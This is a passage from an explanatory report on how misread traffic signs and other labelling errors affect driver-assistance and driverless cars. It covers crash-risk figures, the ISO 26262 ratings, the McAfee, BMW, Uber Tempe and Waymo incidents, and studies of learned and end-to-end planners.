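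Smaller differences in speed also matter. According to a World Health Organization (WHO) infographic, a car needs 27 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 36 metres from 60 km/h and 58 metres from 80 km/h. If a pedestrian is standing 36 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time, one at 60 km/h just touches the pedestrian, and one at 80 km/h hits the pedestrian at 62 km/h. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* estimates that every 1% increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. This rule describes average speeds on a road and may not hold for a single car that suddenly drives at more than three times the limit.

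*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian. Severe crashes were overrepresented in the records, so the study weighted the cases to match national figures. It estimated that the risk of serious or fatal injury reaches 10% at an impact speed of 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h, and that the risk of death reaches 50% at 68 km/h.

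Their formulas can also be used to estimate the risk at the 20 and 70 km/h limits. For a pedestrian and vehicle that are average for the sample, the formulas give the following risks.

| Impact speed | Serious or fatal injury | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | about 7% | about 0.2% |
| 70 km/h | about 88% | about 50% |

These risks are based on the car's speed at impact, and many drivers brake before they hit someone. The study also left out pedestrians under 16, so it does not cover the children that low speed limits near schools are meant to protect.

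The type of vehicle also makes a large difference. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary by IIHS, the American insurance institute that carried out the study, compares a car and a pickup truck of typical height. As impact speed rises from 15 to 35 mph, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury increases from 9% to 52% with the car and from 11% to 91% with the pickup. The same misread speed limit may therefore need to be rated as more dangerous for a pickup.

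The calculated danger also depends on the data used. WHO's infographic, which uses figures from 2006, gives a 20% risk of death at 50 km/h and 60% at 80 km/h. Monfort and Mueller's curve gives about 10% at 50 km/h, and IIHS puts the risk above 80% at 80 km/h (50 mph). With the newer figures, a developer would rate moderate speeding in a town as less dangerous and extreme speeding as more dangerous.

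A car that misreads a speed limit takes time to reach the wrong speed. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, going from 20 to 70 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 87 metres. Because bends and traffic can also hold the speed down, the confusion is most dangerous on a straight, empty street where someone might step into the road.

### The danger of a needless stop

False stop signs and limits that are too low can also cause crashes, mainly because of the traffic behind. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second avoids hitting the first only if the gap between them is at least the distance it covers before its driver reacts. Official British stopping distances assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, but according to the road-safety charity Brake, the research organisation TRL found an average of 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the required gap is about 9 metres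 with the official figure and 21 metres with TRL's. Drivers are usually advised to stay two seconds behind, which at this speed is 28 metres and enough in both cases. But The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), a survey report from the British motoring organisation, found that a third of drivers did not know the two-second rule or ignored it.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a stop sign that does not exist. The driver behind is following one second (14 metres) back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first with a speed difference of about 32 km/h. If the first car brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared instead, the second driver can avoid the collision by braking harder than the car in front.

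Gentle braking therefore makes false stop signs less dangerous, but it also makes the car more likely to run real ones. A planner could reduce this conflict by braking gently while the sign is far away and uncertain, and harder only once the camera has a clear view of it.

A needless stop also does much less harm on an empty road than in dense traffic, so a fixed cost of 5 is too simple. Elkan notes that costs can differ from case to case, as when approving a fraudulent credit card payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. A car with rear-facing sensors could adjust the cost of stopping to the traffic behind it. If missing a stop sign still has a cost of 100, the threshold changes as follows.

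| Situation behind the car | Invented cost of a needless stop | Probability above which the car should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 1 | 1% |
| Car at a normal distance | 5 | 4.8% |
| Lorry very close behind | 50 | 33% |

Similarly, missing a sign poses little danger at an empty junction with a clear view in every direction, but the risk is high if another car is approaching from the side.

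### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car manufacturers usually rate a hazard for a whole vehicle function instead of assigning a cost to every confusion of signs. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, uses three ratings:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically impossible) to E4 (common) and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault could cause harm. It does not describe how often the fault occurs.
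- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (hard to control). A hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

Together, the three ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. If none of the ratings is 0, adding them gives the same level as the standard's table. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

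A cruise control that reads a 20 limit as 70 and accelerates could kill a pedestrian, so severity is S3. If the car spends a few per cent of its time on streets with such limits, exposure is E3. An attentive driver would feel the acceleration and brake, which might justify a controllability rating of C1. The total is 7, or level A. In a driverless car, nobody inside can correct the mistake. If pedestrians cannot reliably get out of the way either, controllability becomes C3 and the total rises to 9, or level C. These ratings are only an illustration, and a manufacturer would have to justify each one.

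If drivers correct 99% of these errors in time, only one in 100 can lead to harm. Without a driver, the system would have to make the error 100 times less often to be equally safe. If drivers correct only 90%, it would have to make the error 10 times less often. A driver who has stopped paying attention may correct far fewer, and then the C1 rating was too optimistic for the assisted car as well.

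Removing the driver changes the danger of some sign errors more than others. When a car brakes for a false stop sign, avoiding a collision depends mostly on the driver behind, who is there whether or not the first car has a driver. When the car misses a stop sign or reads a speed limit as too high, avoiding a collision depends much more on the person inside it.

The N-version study includes no rating for controllability. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that normally multiplies the probability of a failure by its severity and by a score for how likely someone is to detect it before it causes harm. The researchers omitted detection because their system works in real time, leaving:

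risk = probability × severity

The probabilities come from the benchmark's test images, so a confusion counts for more if the sign is common there, even if cars rarely pass it. The score is useful for comparing networks on the same images, but it doesn't account for a real car's exposure or a driver's ability to intervene.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera or a software bug. But a network can misread a sign even when every component works as designed. That problem falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which does not assign the levels A to D.

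## What has happened in vehicles on the road?

Most reports of misread signs on public roads come from owners, journalists, regulators and accident investigators. An owner can see the speed limit on the display and feel the car accelerate, but usually cannot tell what the camera detected or whether the limit came from the map. Most published cases therefore give good evidence of what the car did but much weaker evidence of why it did it.

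### Cars that accelerated to a false speed limit

The clearest speed-limit case was an experiment published by the security company McAfee in 2020, in which a 2016 Tesla read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph. No check in the car rejected the 50 mph increase, and its cruise control began to accelerate. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reported that the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely. Because the researchers altered the sign themselves and observed both the reading and the acceleration, every step from the sign to the car's response is documented.

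McAfee's experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen in traffic. It worked only when the driver switched on an assistance function in a particular sequence before the car reached the sign. The cars used cameras from Mobileye, a supplier Tesla stopped using in 2016, and Mobileye's newest camera did not make the same mistake in McAfee's tests. McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool a person, and that it had designed the system to assist drivers rather than replace them.

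The Ojo-Yoshida Report's *BMW Fiasco* describes an unstaged incident, reported by the Sunday Times in 2023, in which a BMW X5 tried to reach 110 mph on a 30 mph road in an Essex village. The car had a function that adjusts the cruise control to the detected speed limit. BMW told the driver that the car had no fault and that the sensor had picked up writing or numbers at the side of the road.

A man who appears to be the owner disputed this under a pseudonym in the forum thread *Drivers who speed will be slowed down by EU car tech*. He wrote that the first time the car accelerated, he braked without knowing what had happened. When it accelerated again a few days later, he noticed that it had identified the limit as 110. He found other places where it chose 90 or 100. He says that he demonstrated the fault to a journalist, who recorded it, and that the dealer reproduced it in another BMW. He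 also says that there was no sign nearby that the car could have misread, and that he could make the error appear or disappear by moving the front wheels about 15 centimetres to one side.

The evidence for the false limit and the acceleration is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't establish where the false limit came from. If the owner is right about the 15 centimetres, a simple map error is unlikely, because satellite navigation normally locates a car only to within a few metres. A camera detection with a score close to the confidence threshold would fit better, since a slightly different view could move the score across the threshold. The owner suspected electronic interference, and only recorded data from the car could settle the question.

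The industry analyst Colin Barnden pointed out that no British sign shows 110 mph, but German signs can show 110 km/h. The classifier may have had a class for 110 because BMW sells the same system in several countries. If so, no later stage of the software removed a limit that could not exist in Britain.

Two owners of Volkswagen Tiguans also complained to The Times, according to Business Insider. One said that his car treated a 30 mph street in East Yorkshire as a 100 mph road and began to accelerate. The forum thread also mentions a newspaper report of a BMW iX that set the wrong limit and accelerated so quickly that its driver lost control and crashed. That would be the most serious outcome among these cases, but the forum post is a second-hand account and doesn't establish why the car accelerated.

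The evidence for a similar error in a Kia is even weaker. Washington's article *Kia EV9 Owner Says 'It Was Time to Get Up to 90'* relies on a Reddit post by a driver from New York's Hudson Valley, where several roads have numbers such as 9D and 9H. The driver wrote that a Kia EV9 had read these route signs as speed limits of 90 or 95 mph. The EV9 only displayed the false limit. A different car, an EV6 with automatic speed adjustment, tried to speed up to 90 mph at least once, although the article's headline attributes this to the EV9.

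A "9H" sign could plausibly be misread as 90, because the H is where the zero would be. Another EV6 owner reported seeing a false 95 a couple of times but didn't say which sign caused it. A reader of the article doubted the 9H story, arguing that the driver, not the sign, sets the top speed. According to Kia's manual, the set speed can follow the detected limit on faster roads, so the story is possible. But it comes from one driver, and nobody has confirmed any step of it.

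The danger in all these cases came from the connection between sign recognition and cruise control. Barnden's own car only displays speed limits. He said that on a 70 mph motorway, the display changed to 5 mph and stayed there for about 30 miles, until the car passed another speed limit sign. He ignored the display, but said that if the car had slowed to 5 mph, a lorry might have hit it from behind.

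### A changing label in Tempe

The most detailed public record of a wrong label passing through a self-driving system concerns a pedestrian rather than a sign. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

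Uber's software used an object's class to predict where it would go next. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but ignored them and started again whenever the class changed.

The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classed her as a pedestrian.

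| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
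| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

She was walking across the road towards the car's lane throughout. The software had to compare her positions over time to recognise this sideways movement, but it stopped using her earlier positions each time it changed her class. Keeping one wrong class would not necessarily have solved the problem. While the class stayed the same, the software expected her to travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there.

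A steady "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it continuously classed them as a pedestrian and measured their movement. But it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, short of the collision point. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 metres remained. Stopping would then have taken about 27 metres, even if the car had immediately braked at the full 7 metres per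 second squared.

The car struck the woman at 39 mph. Braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but two other design choices prevented this. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking as hard as possible.

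Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

Every step from the first detection to the impact is documented in this case, but the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, rather than the wrong label. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing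 factors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when the software reclassifies it. Uber claimed that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This was Uber's own assessment of a crash its engineers already knew in detail, so it does not show how well the new version would have handled an unfamiliar case.

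### Driverless cars in closed motorway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into motorway roadworks at speed. Waymo explained the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

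The first events took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo states that the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" and entered planned roadworks. This documents the input, the recognition failure and the action, though only in the manufacturer's words, and does not identify which stage failed. The detector may have missed the signs, the classifier may have had no suitable class for them, or a later stage may have classed them as not applying to the car. Because the closures were planned, someone knew about them beforehand, but that information either did not reach the cars or did not keep them out.

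On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both. If only the second happened, the perception software could have been entirely correct and the planner would still have chosen the wrong action. The evidence therefore doesn't show that all 13 events involved misread signs. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported that the cars drove past flashing lights as well as signs and cones.

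The 13 events also came in clusters, as errors in shared software tend to, so they probably came from far fewer separate errors. A human driver who misses a closure sign doesn't make the next driver more likely to miss it, unless the next driver copies the first.

Waymo restricted motorway driving after each group of events. Its recall report is dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026), and all the affected cars had new software by 29 June. The update makes the cars better at recognising roadworks and gives roadworks more priority over other hazards, which addresses both suggested causes. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in roadworks, similar to the option of easing off the accelerator for an uncertain stop sign. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a closed section.

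### Why driverless cars passed school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that folds out from the side. Drivers must usually stop while children get on or off. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

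Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the affected cars had already stopped, or were stopping, for the bus, and it did not attribute the problem to a failure to recognise the stop arm or the lights. The software includes a rule that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that Waymo began to introduce in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

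According to this account, the car recognised the bus well enough to stop for it, and the error arose in prediction and in the order of priorities, so a better classifier would not have prevented it. Waymo linked 12 police tickets to this behaviour and reported no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it formally decided on the recall in December.

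Some of the other passes may have had different causes. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. An Austin school official told School Transportation News that some Waymo cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, which does not match the behaviour Waymo described.

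### When a person supplies the wrong label

On the morning of 12 January 2026, after the correction, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

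The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

In this case, a person did the classifier's job. The software's uncertainty triggered a request to the agent, and the car waited for a reply. The agent's wrong answer entered the pipeline as a label and ended the wait, because the planner acted on it as it would have acted on a wrong label from a network.

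The form of the question may have mattered because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the agent saw no school bus or saw one without active signals. The answer also did not include a confidence score, so an agent guessing from a poor image would have sent the same answer as one who was almost certain.

The record documents the question, the agent's answer and the car's movement, but the NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The cause might be the picture the agent received, the time available, the wording or a simple slip. The NTSB describes its information as preliminary and is still working to determine the probable cause. Two days after the NTSB published that information, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline "NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal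 School Bus Passing" (2026). The record shows that the answer was wrong, but the headline presents an inference about the cause as the investigators' finding.

One wrong answer also does not show that remote assistance makes driverless cars less safe overall. Judging that would require a company to disclose how often agents answer such questions, how often they are wrong and how often they correct the software. School Bus Fleet later reported that a Senate investigation had raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use these agents.

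Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses in the following months. The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the regulator also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. Those causes could include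 a correction that only partly worked, wrong answers from remote staff, or lights or stop arms that the cameras missed.

### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports can't give an error rate, because they record only some of the errors and not the number of opportunities to make them. The school-bus passes in Austin came to light because the buses there carry cameras. A Waymo car that ignored a stop sign on an empty street at night would probably leave no public record. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, it judged that there was a high likelihood of similar earlier incidents, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The known cases are a minimum, and nobody outside the company can say how many more there were.

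Reports from private owners have a different bias, towards dramatic errors. A car that surges towards 110 mph in a village makes the newspapers, but one that reads 60 as 50 only annoys its driver for a few minutes. Signs that the car misses are even harder to notice, because an attentive driver obeys them anyway.

Incident reports miss nearly all the errors that a driver or a later stage of the software keeps from causing harm. Which? interviewed the owner of a Hyundai i20 that had given the limit as 80 mph in a 30 mph zone, an error that would never appear in accident statistics if she ignored it. Every car in a recent test by the British research centre Thatcham also displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The Tempe investigation reconstructed a single trip on a route that Uber's cars had driven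 about 50,000 times, so it cannot show how often the software had changed a pedestrian's classification on earlier trips without consequence.

US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by The Ojo-Yoshida Report, said that these records include many cars travelling too fast for the road or the weather. But a car's speed alone does not show whether it was going too fast because of a misread sign, an outdated map or the driver's own setting.

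Comparisons with human drivers lack the same numbers. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week and that it is confident they do better than people. These figures don't give comparable rates, because the first doesn't include how many times drivers met a stopped bus, and Waymo's "encounters" may include buses that had not stopped for children.

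Austin allows a slightly better comparison because the same cameras record all vehicles. School Transportation News reported that the school district saw 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it installed the cameras and now sees a little over 7,000. The district attributed 23 passes to Waymo from the start of the school year in August 2025 to late January 2026. That pace would give about 45 in a full school year, or roughly 0.6% of the total. Waymo's cars would have been safer than the average driver around buses only if they made up more than 0.6% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Without knowing that share, we can't tell whether they were safer.

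Waymo has much stronger figures for crashes. According to NPR, the company claims that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Two independent analyses supported the general conclusion that its cars are safer. These figures measure harm from all causes, which matters more to the public than the accuracy of sign recognition. But none of the school-bus passes described here ended in a crash, so a fleet could illegally pass many more buses without any change in its injury statistics.

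## Does the problem change when a neural network plans the driving?

Most of the planners described so far follow rules that programmers wrote, but developers increasingly train a neural network to choose the path and speed instead. A misread sign can still make such a car speed or run a stop line, but engineers find it harder to predict or explain how the car responds to a sign.

### Learned planners and end-to-end models

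A learned planner replaces only the planning stage. A separate perception system still gives the planner a list of lanes, vehicles and signs, and the planner has learned from recorded or simulated driving how to act on it. Engineers can still read each sign's label before the planner uses it.

An end-to-end model turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a trajectory (a path with speeds for the next few seconds) or directly into steering and braking. Its layers pass each other embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning emerges during training. None of these numbers has to stand for a speed limit of 50. Some end-to-end models also output readable labels, such as those for objects around the car.

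Developers also call training "end-to-end" when it adjusts every part of the system, including the part that processes images, to reduce the error in the final trajectory. A system trained this way can still consist of separate parts that pass readable labels to one another.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design. The model's parts exchange embeddings and learn together, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout in a structured form. A diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also shows a vision-language model, a network that processes pictures and text together. A final stage combines this network's output with the sensor data to produce driving actions and predictions about other road users.

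Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that both companies train their models end to end. It distinguishes Waymo's commercial system from EMMA, an earlier research prototype that turned camera images directly into trajectories, objects and road elements. EMMA's developers reported that its spatial reasoning was poor and that it needed too much computing power.

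Waymo (2026) warns that pure end-to-end designs risk "black box failures" and says it has added an independent layer to its own system. The company's head of onboard software argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot reload after a mistake. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with companies that rely on single end-to-end systems.

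### Planners with perfect sign labels

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners obey signs when perception makes no mistakes. Its simulator supplies information about each sign without using a camera or classifier. The benchmark covers 34 signs from the Russian traffic code in 29 types of scenario, with 5,800 test scenes on road layouts taken from maps of Moscow.

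The team designed the scenes so that a car would rarely obey a sign by accident. When a sign closes a road, for example, the shortest route leads through that road. At a junction where the car must give way, the simulator releases a line of other cars just as the car approaches. A run counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

The researchers compared 17 planners. Eight were standard planners, some learned and some based on a simple formula for following other cars. Another eight were the same planners with added rules that forced them to obey the sign. The last was a version of PlanT-2, one of the standard learned planners, with further training on signs. The table shows five of the 17.

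| Planner | Reached the destination | Obeyed the sign and reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard planner (a car-following formula) | 51.8% | 9.0% |
| CaRL (learned) | 73.7% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 (learned) | 56.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after training on signs | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with added rules | 81.3% | 80.0% |

CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but had the lowest success rate of all on the benchmark. The usual driving score, which doesn't measure obedience to each sign, also predicted success poorly. Across the eight standard planners and the retrained PlanT-2, its rank correlation with success was −0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the planners in the same order.

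The standard planners had no explicit access to traffic rules, which makes their low scores less surprising. The results mainly show that a planner can learn to drive fairly well without learning to obey signs.

To retrain PlanT-2, the team ran the eight rule-following planners on 23,200 other scenes and collected 36,828 of the planners' best successful drives as examples. They also gave PlanT-2 an input for signs and a memory that stores the sign currently in force, including the number on a speed limit sign. This memory works like the stored limit in conventional software and would presumably preserve a wrong number in the same way.

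Even with perfect labels, the retrained planner violated the sign in 198 of the 5,800 runs (3.4%). More than a third of these violations occurred at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where the car must also judge what other road users will do. In another 1,430 runs (24.7%), the car obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination, sometimes because it crashed or left the road.

### What happens without the label

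The researchers then removed the identity of every sign from the retrained planner's input. The planner could still detect an object at the roadside but could not tell which sign it was. The researchers repeated 580 of the test scenes with and without the signs' identities.

| Type of sign | Success with the label | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 55.5% | 12.6% |
| Speed | 96.3% | 17.5% |
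| Obstacles and closed lanes | 83.8% | 5.6% |
| Routing | 65.6% | 23.4% |
| All | 72.8% | 15.4% |

Success fell by 57.4 percentage points, so the planner had learned to use the signs and not just to drive better in general. The share of runs in which it obeyed the sign, whether or not it reached the destination, fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. The only exception was pedestrian crossing signs, which the car obeyed in every run under both conditions because it could tell what to do from the road markings and the pedestrians.

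The planner's rates of obeying signs in this smaller test do not match those in the full test, where it obeyed 96.6% of all signs but only about 81% of those at pedestrian crossings. Smirnova and colleagues do not explain the difference. The difference is much too small to account for the drop without labels, but the exact percentages are less certain than they appear.

Removing a sign's identity resembles missing the sign. The team did not test false detections or signs mistaken for one another, but their training method suggests what might happen. For signs that restrict the car's direction, they gave the planner a route along the forbidden road and trained it to follow the sign instead. A planner trained this way would probably leave a correct route because of a false detection. All its training labels were correct, so it had no examples from which to learn when to distrust a label.

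### Changing a planner's internal predictions

Researchers can also test how errors spread inside a network by changing its internal numbers. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on three models' predictions about other vehicles. One model had learned by copying recorded drivers, one by trial and error in simulation, and one by predicting how several vehicles would move. The models received the positions of vehicles and a map, not camera images.

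The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's internal numbers. One probe read where a nearby vehicle would be in one to four seconds, and another read where the model's own car would be. To change a prediction, the team altered the numbers that represented the other vehicle:

*g*′ = *g* + *α* · *w*

Here *g* is the original list of numbers, *w* is the probe's direction for the chosen future position (averaged over the prediction times), and *α* sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then processed the altered numbers, and the second probe showed whether the car's plan had changed.

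In some cases, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan improved. The plan changed as intended in slightly over 60% of cases for each of the three models (36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64). Correcting a wrong prediction improved the plan in 20 of 34 cases across the three models.

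An internal error can therefore alter the plan much as a wrong label can, even if the network never outputs a label. The researchers usually chose changes that called for a response, so the cases where the plan stayed the same do not show that the models tolerate errors. For instance, the model that copied drivers failed to speed up in 11 of the 15 cases where it should have.

Jeon and colleagues also found that information about a vehicle on a collision course became prominent inside the models only in about the last second before impact. When they removed all the other vehicles from a scene, the models left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. The models had apparently learned to rely on traffic as a cue. A planner could similarly learn to stop where other cars usually stop, and then fail to stop at a sign on an empty road.

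The study did not include signs and excluded scenes with traffic lights. Its probes divided the surroundings into squares 12.5 metres wide, nearly the distance a car needs to stop from 30 mph with hard braking, so they were too coarse to show whether the car planned to stop before or after a line.

### Stop signs in four end-to-end systems

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested four research systems in the driving simulator CARLA. MILE turns camera images directly into control commands. Transfuser, InterFuser and LMDrive produce a trajectory, which a conventional controller then follows. LMDrive is built around a large language model that can also process images, and InterFuser adds a safety module that adjusts the car's speed in response to nearby vehicles and obstacles.

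On one set of ten routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, Transfuser ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre, MILE ran 0.73, and InterFuser and LMDrive ran none. Transfuser and MILE also had clearly higher rates than the other two on three more sets of routes.

Late braking probably does not explain Transfuser's violations, because the car never drove faster than about 14 km/h and could stop from that speed in about 2 metres. But the result does not show whether the network failed to detect the signs or detected them and drove on. In a modular system, engineers could check whether the perception module had passed a stop sign to the planner.

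LMDrive left the assigned route on at least half of its journeys, so it may have a clean record partly because it met fewer stop signs. InterFuser's safety module deals with vehicles and obstacles, so it does not obviously explain that system's good result. A rate per kilometre also does not measure the share of stop signs a system obeyed.

Transfuser still came second overall on all four sets of routes. The scoring system multiplies a car's score by 0.8 each time it runs a stop sign, so a car that runs three keeps 51% of its score.

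Li and colleagues also compared the four end-to-end systems with four modular ones at junctions with a yield sign. They calculated the starting positions so that a safe choice always existed. None of the end-to-end systems reliably gave way, whereas three of the modular systems could wait safely. But both groups often broke the rules, and the researchers judged their overall failure rates in critical situations comparable.

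Two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and MILE, drove through a red light when tested with one. They had usually crossed safely when a light changed from green to yellow as they approached, but probably because they ignored the lights altogether. Results also varied between repetitions. In one test of merging into traffic, five runs of InterFuser from the same starting position ended in four different ways, partly because the simulator does not always produce identical sensor data.

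These systems were all slow research models, and companies have developed newer ones since. The comparison is better evidence of what can go wrong in end-to-end driving than of how often today's commercial cars run stop signs.

### What joint training can improve

The main argument for training perception and planning together is that a single label throws information away. An embedding can preserve whether the likely alternative to "limit 50" is 30 or 80, so the car could learn to slow down only where the limit may be 30. (A modular system can also pass on the full list of probabilities.)

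Joint training can also make the network concentrate on the errors that affect driving. Let *θ* be the adjustable settings of the part that processes images, *h* the embedding it produces, *τ* the planned trajectory and *L* the difference between that trajectory and an example of good driving. Training adjusts *θ* according to the chain rule:

∂*L*/∂*θ* = (∂*L*/∂*τ*) × (∂*τ*/∂*h*) × (∂*h*/∂*θ*)

If two warning signs call for the same driving, confusing them barely changes the trajectory. The middle factor is then close to zero, so training does little to separate them. Confusing a limit of 20 with one of 70 changes the trajectory a great deal, so training corrects that error much more strongly. The effect is similar to using a cost matrix, but nobody has to fill in the entries by hand.

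However, *L* measures distance from the example, not danger. A car that rolls slowly over a stop line may end up only a few metres from where a careful driver would have stopped, so the training penalty is small even if a cyclist is crossing. Examples of rare signs also have little weight in the average, as they do when developers train a classifier.

A jointly trained planner could also learn to tolerate common perception errors. If the camera often misreads 60 as 120 in rain, the planner may learn to give less weight to a reading of 120 on a wet road lined with houses. It can learn this only from errors that occur often enough in its training data. None of the studies described here compared the same system with and without joint training on misread signs, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

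### What becomes harder without a label

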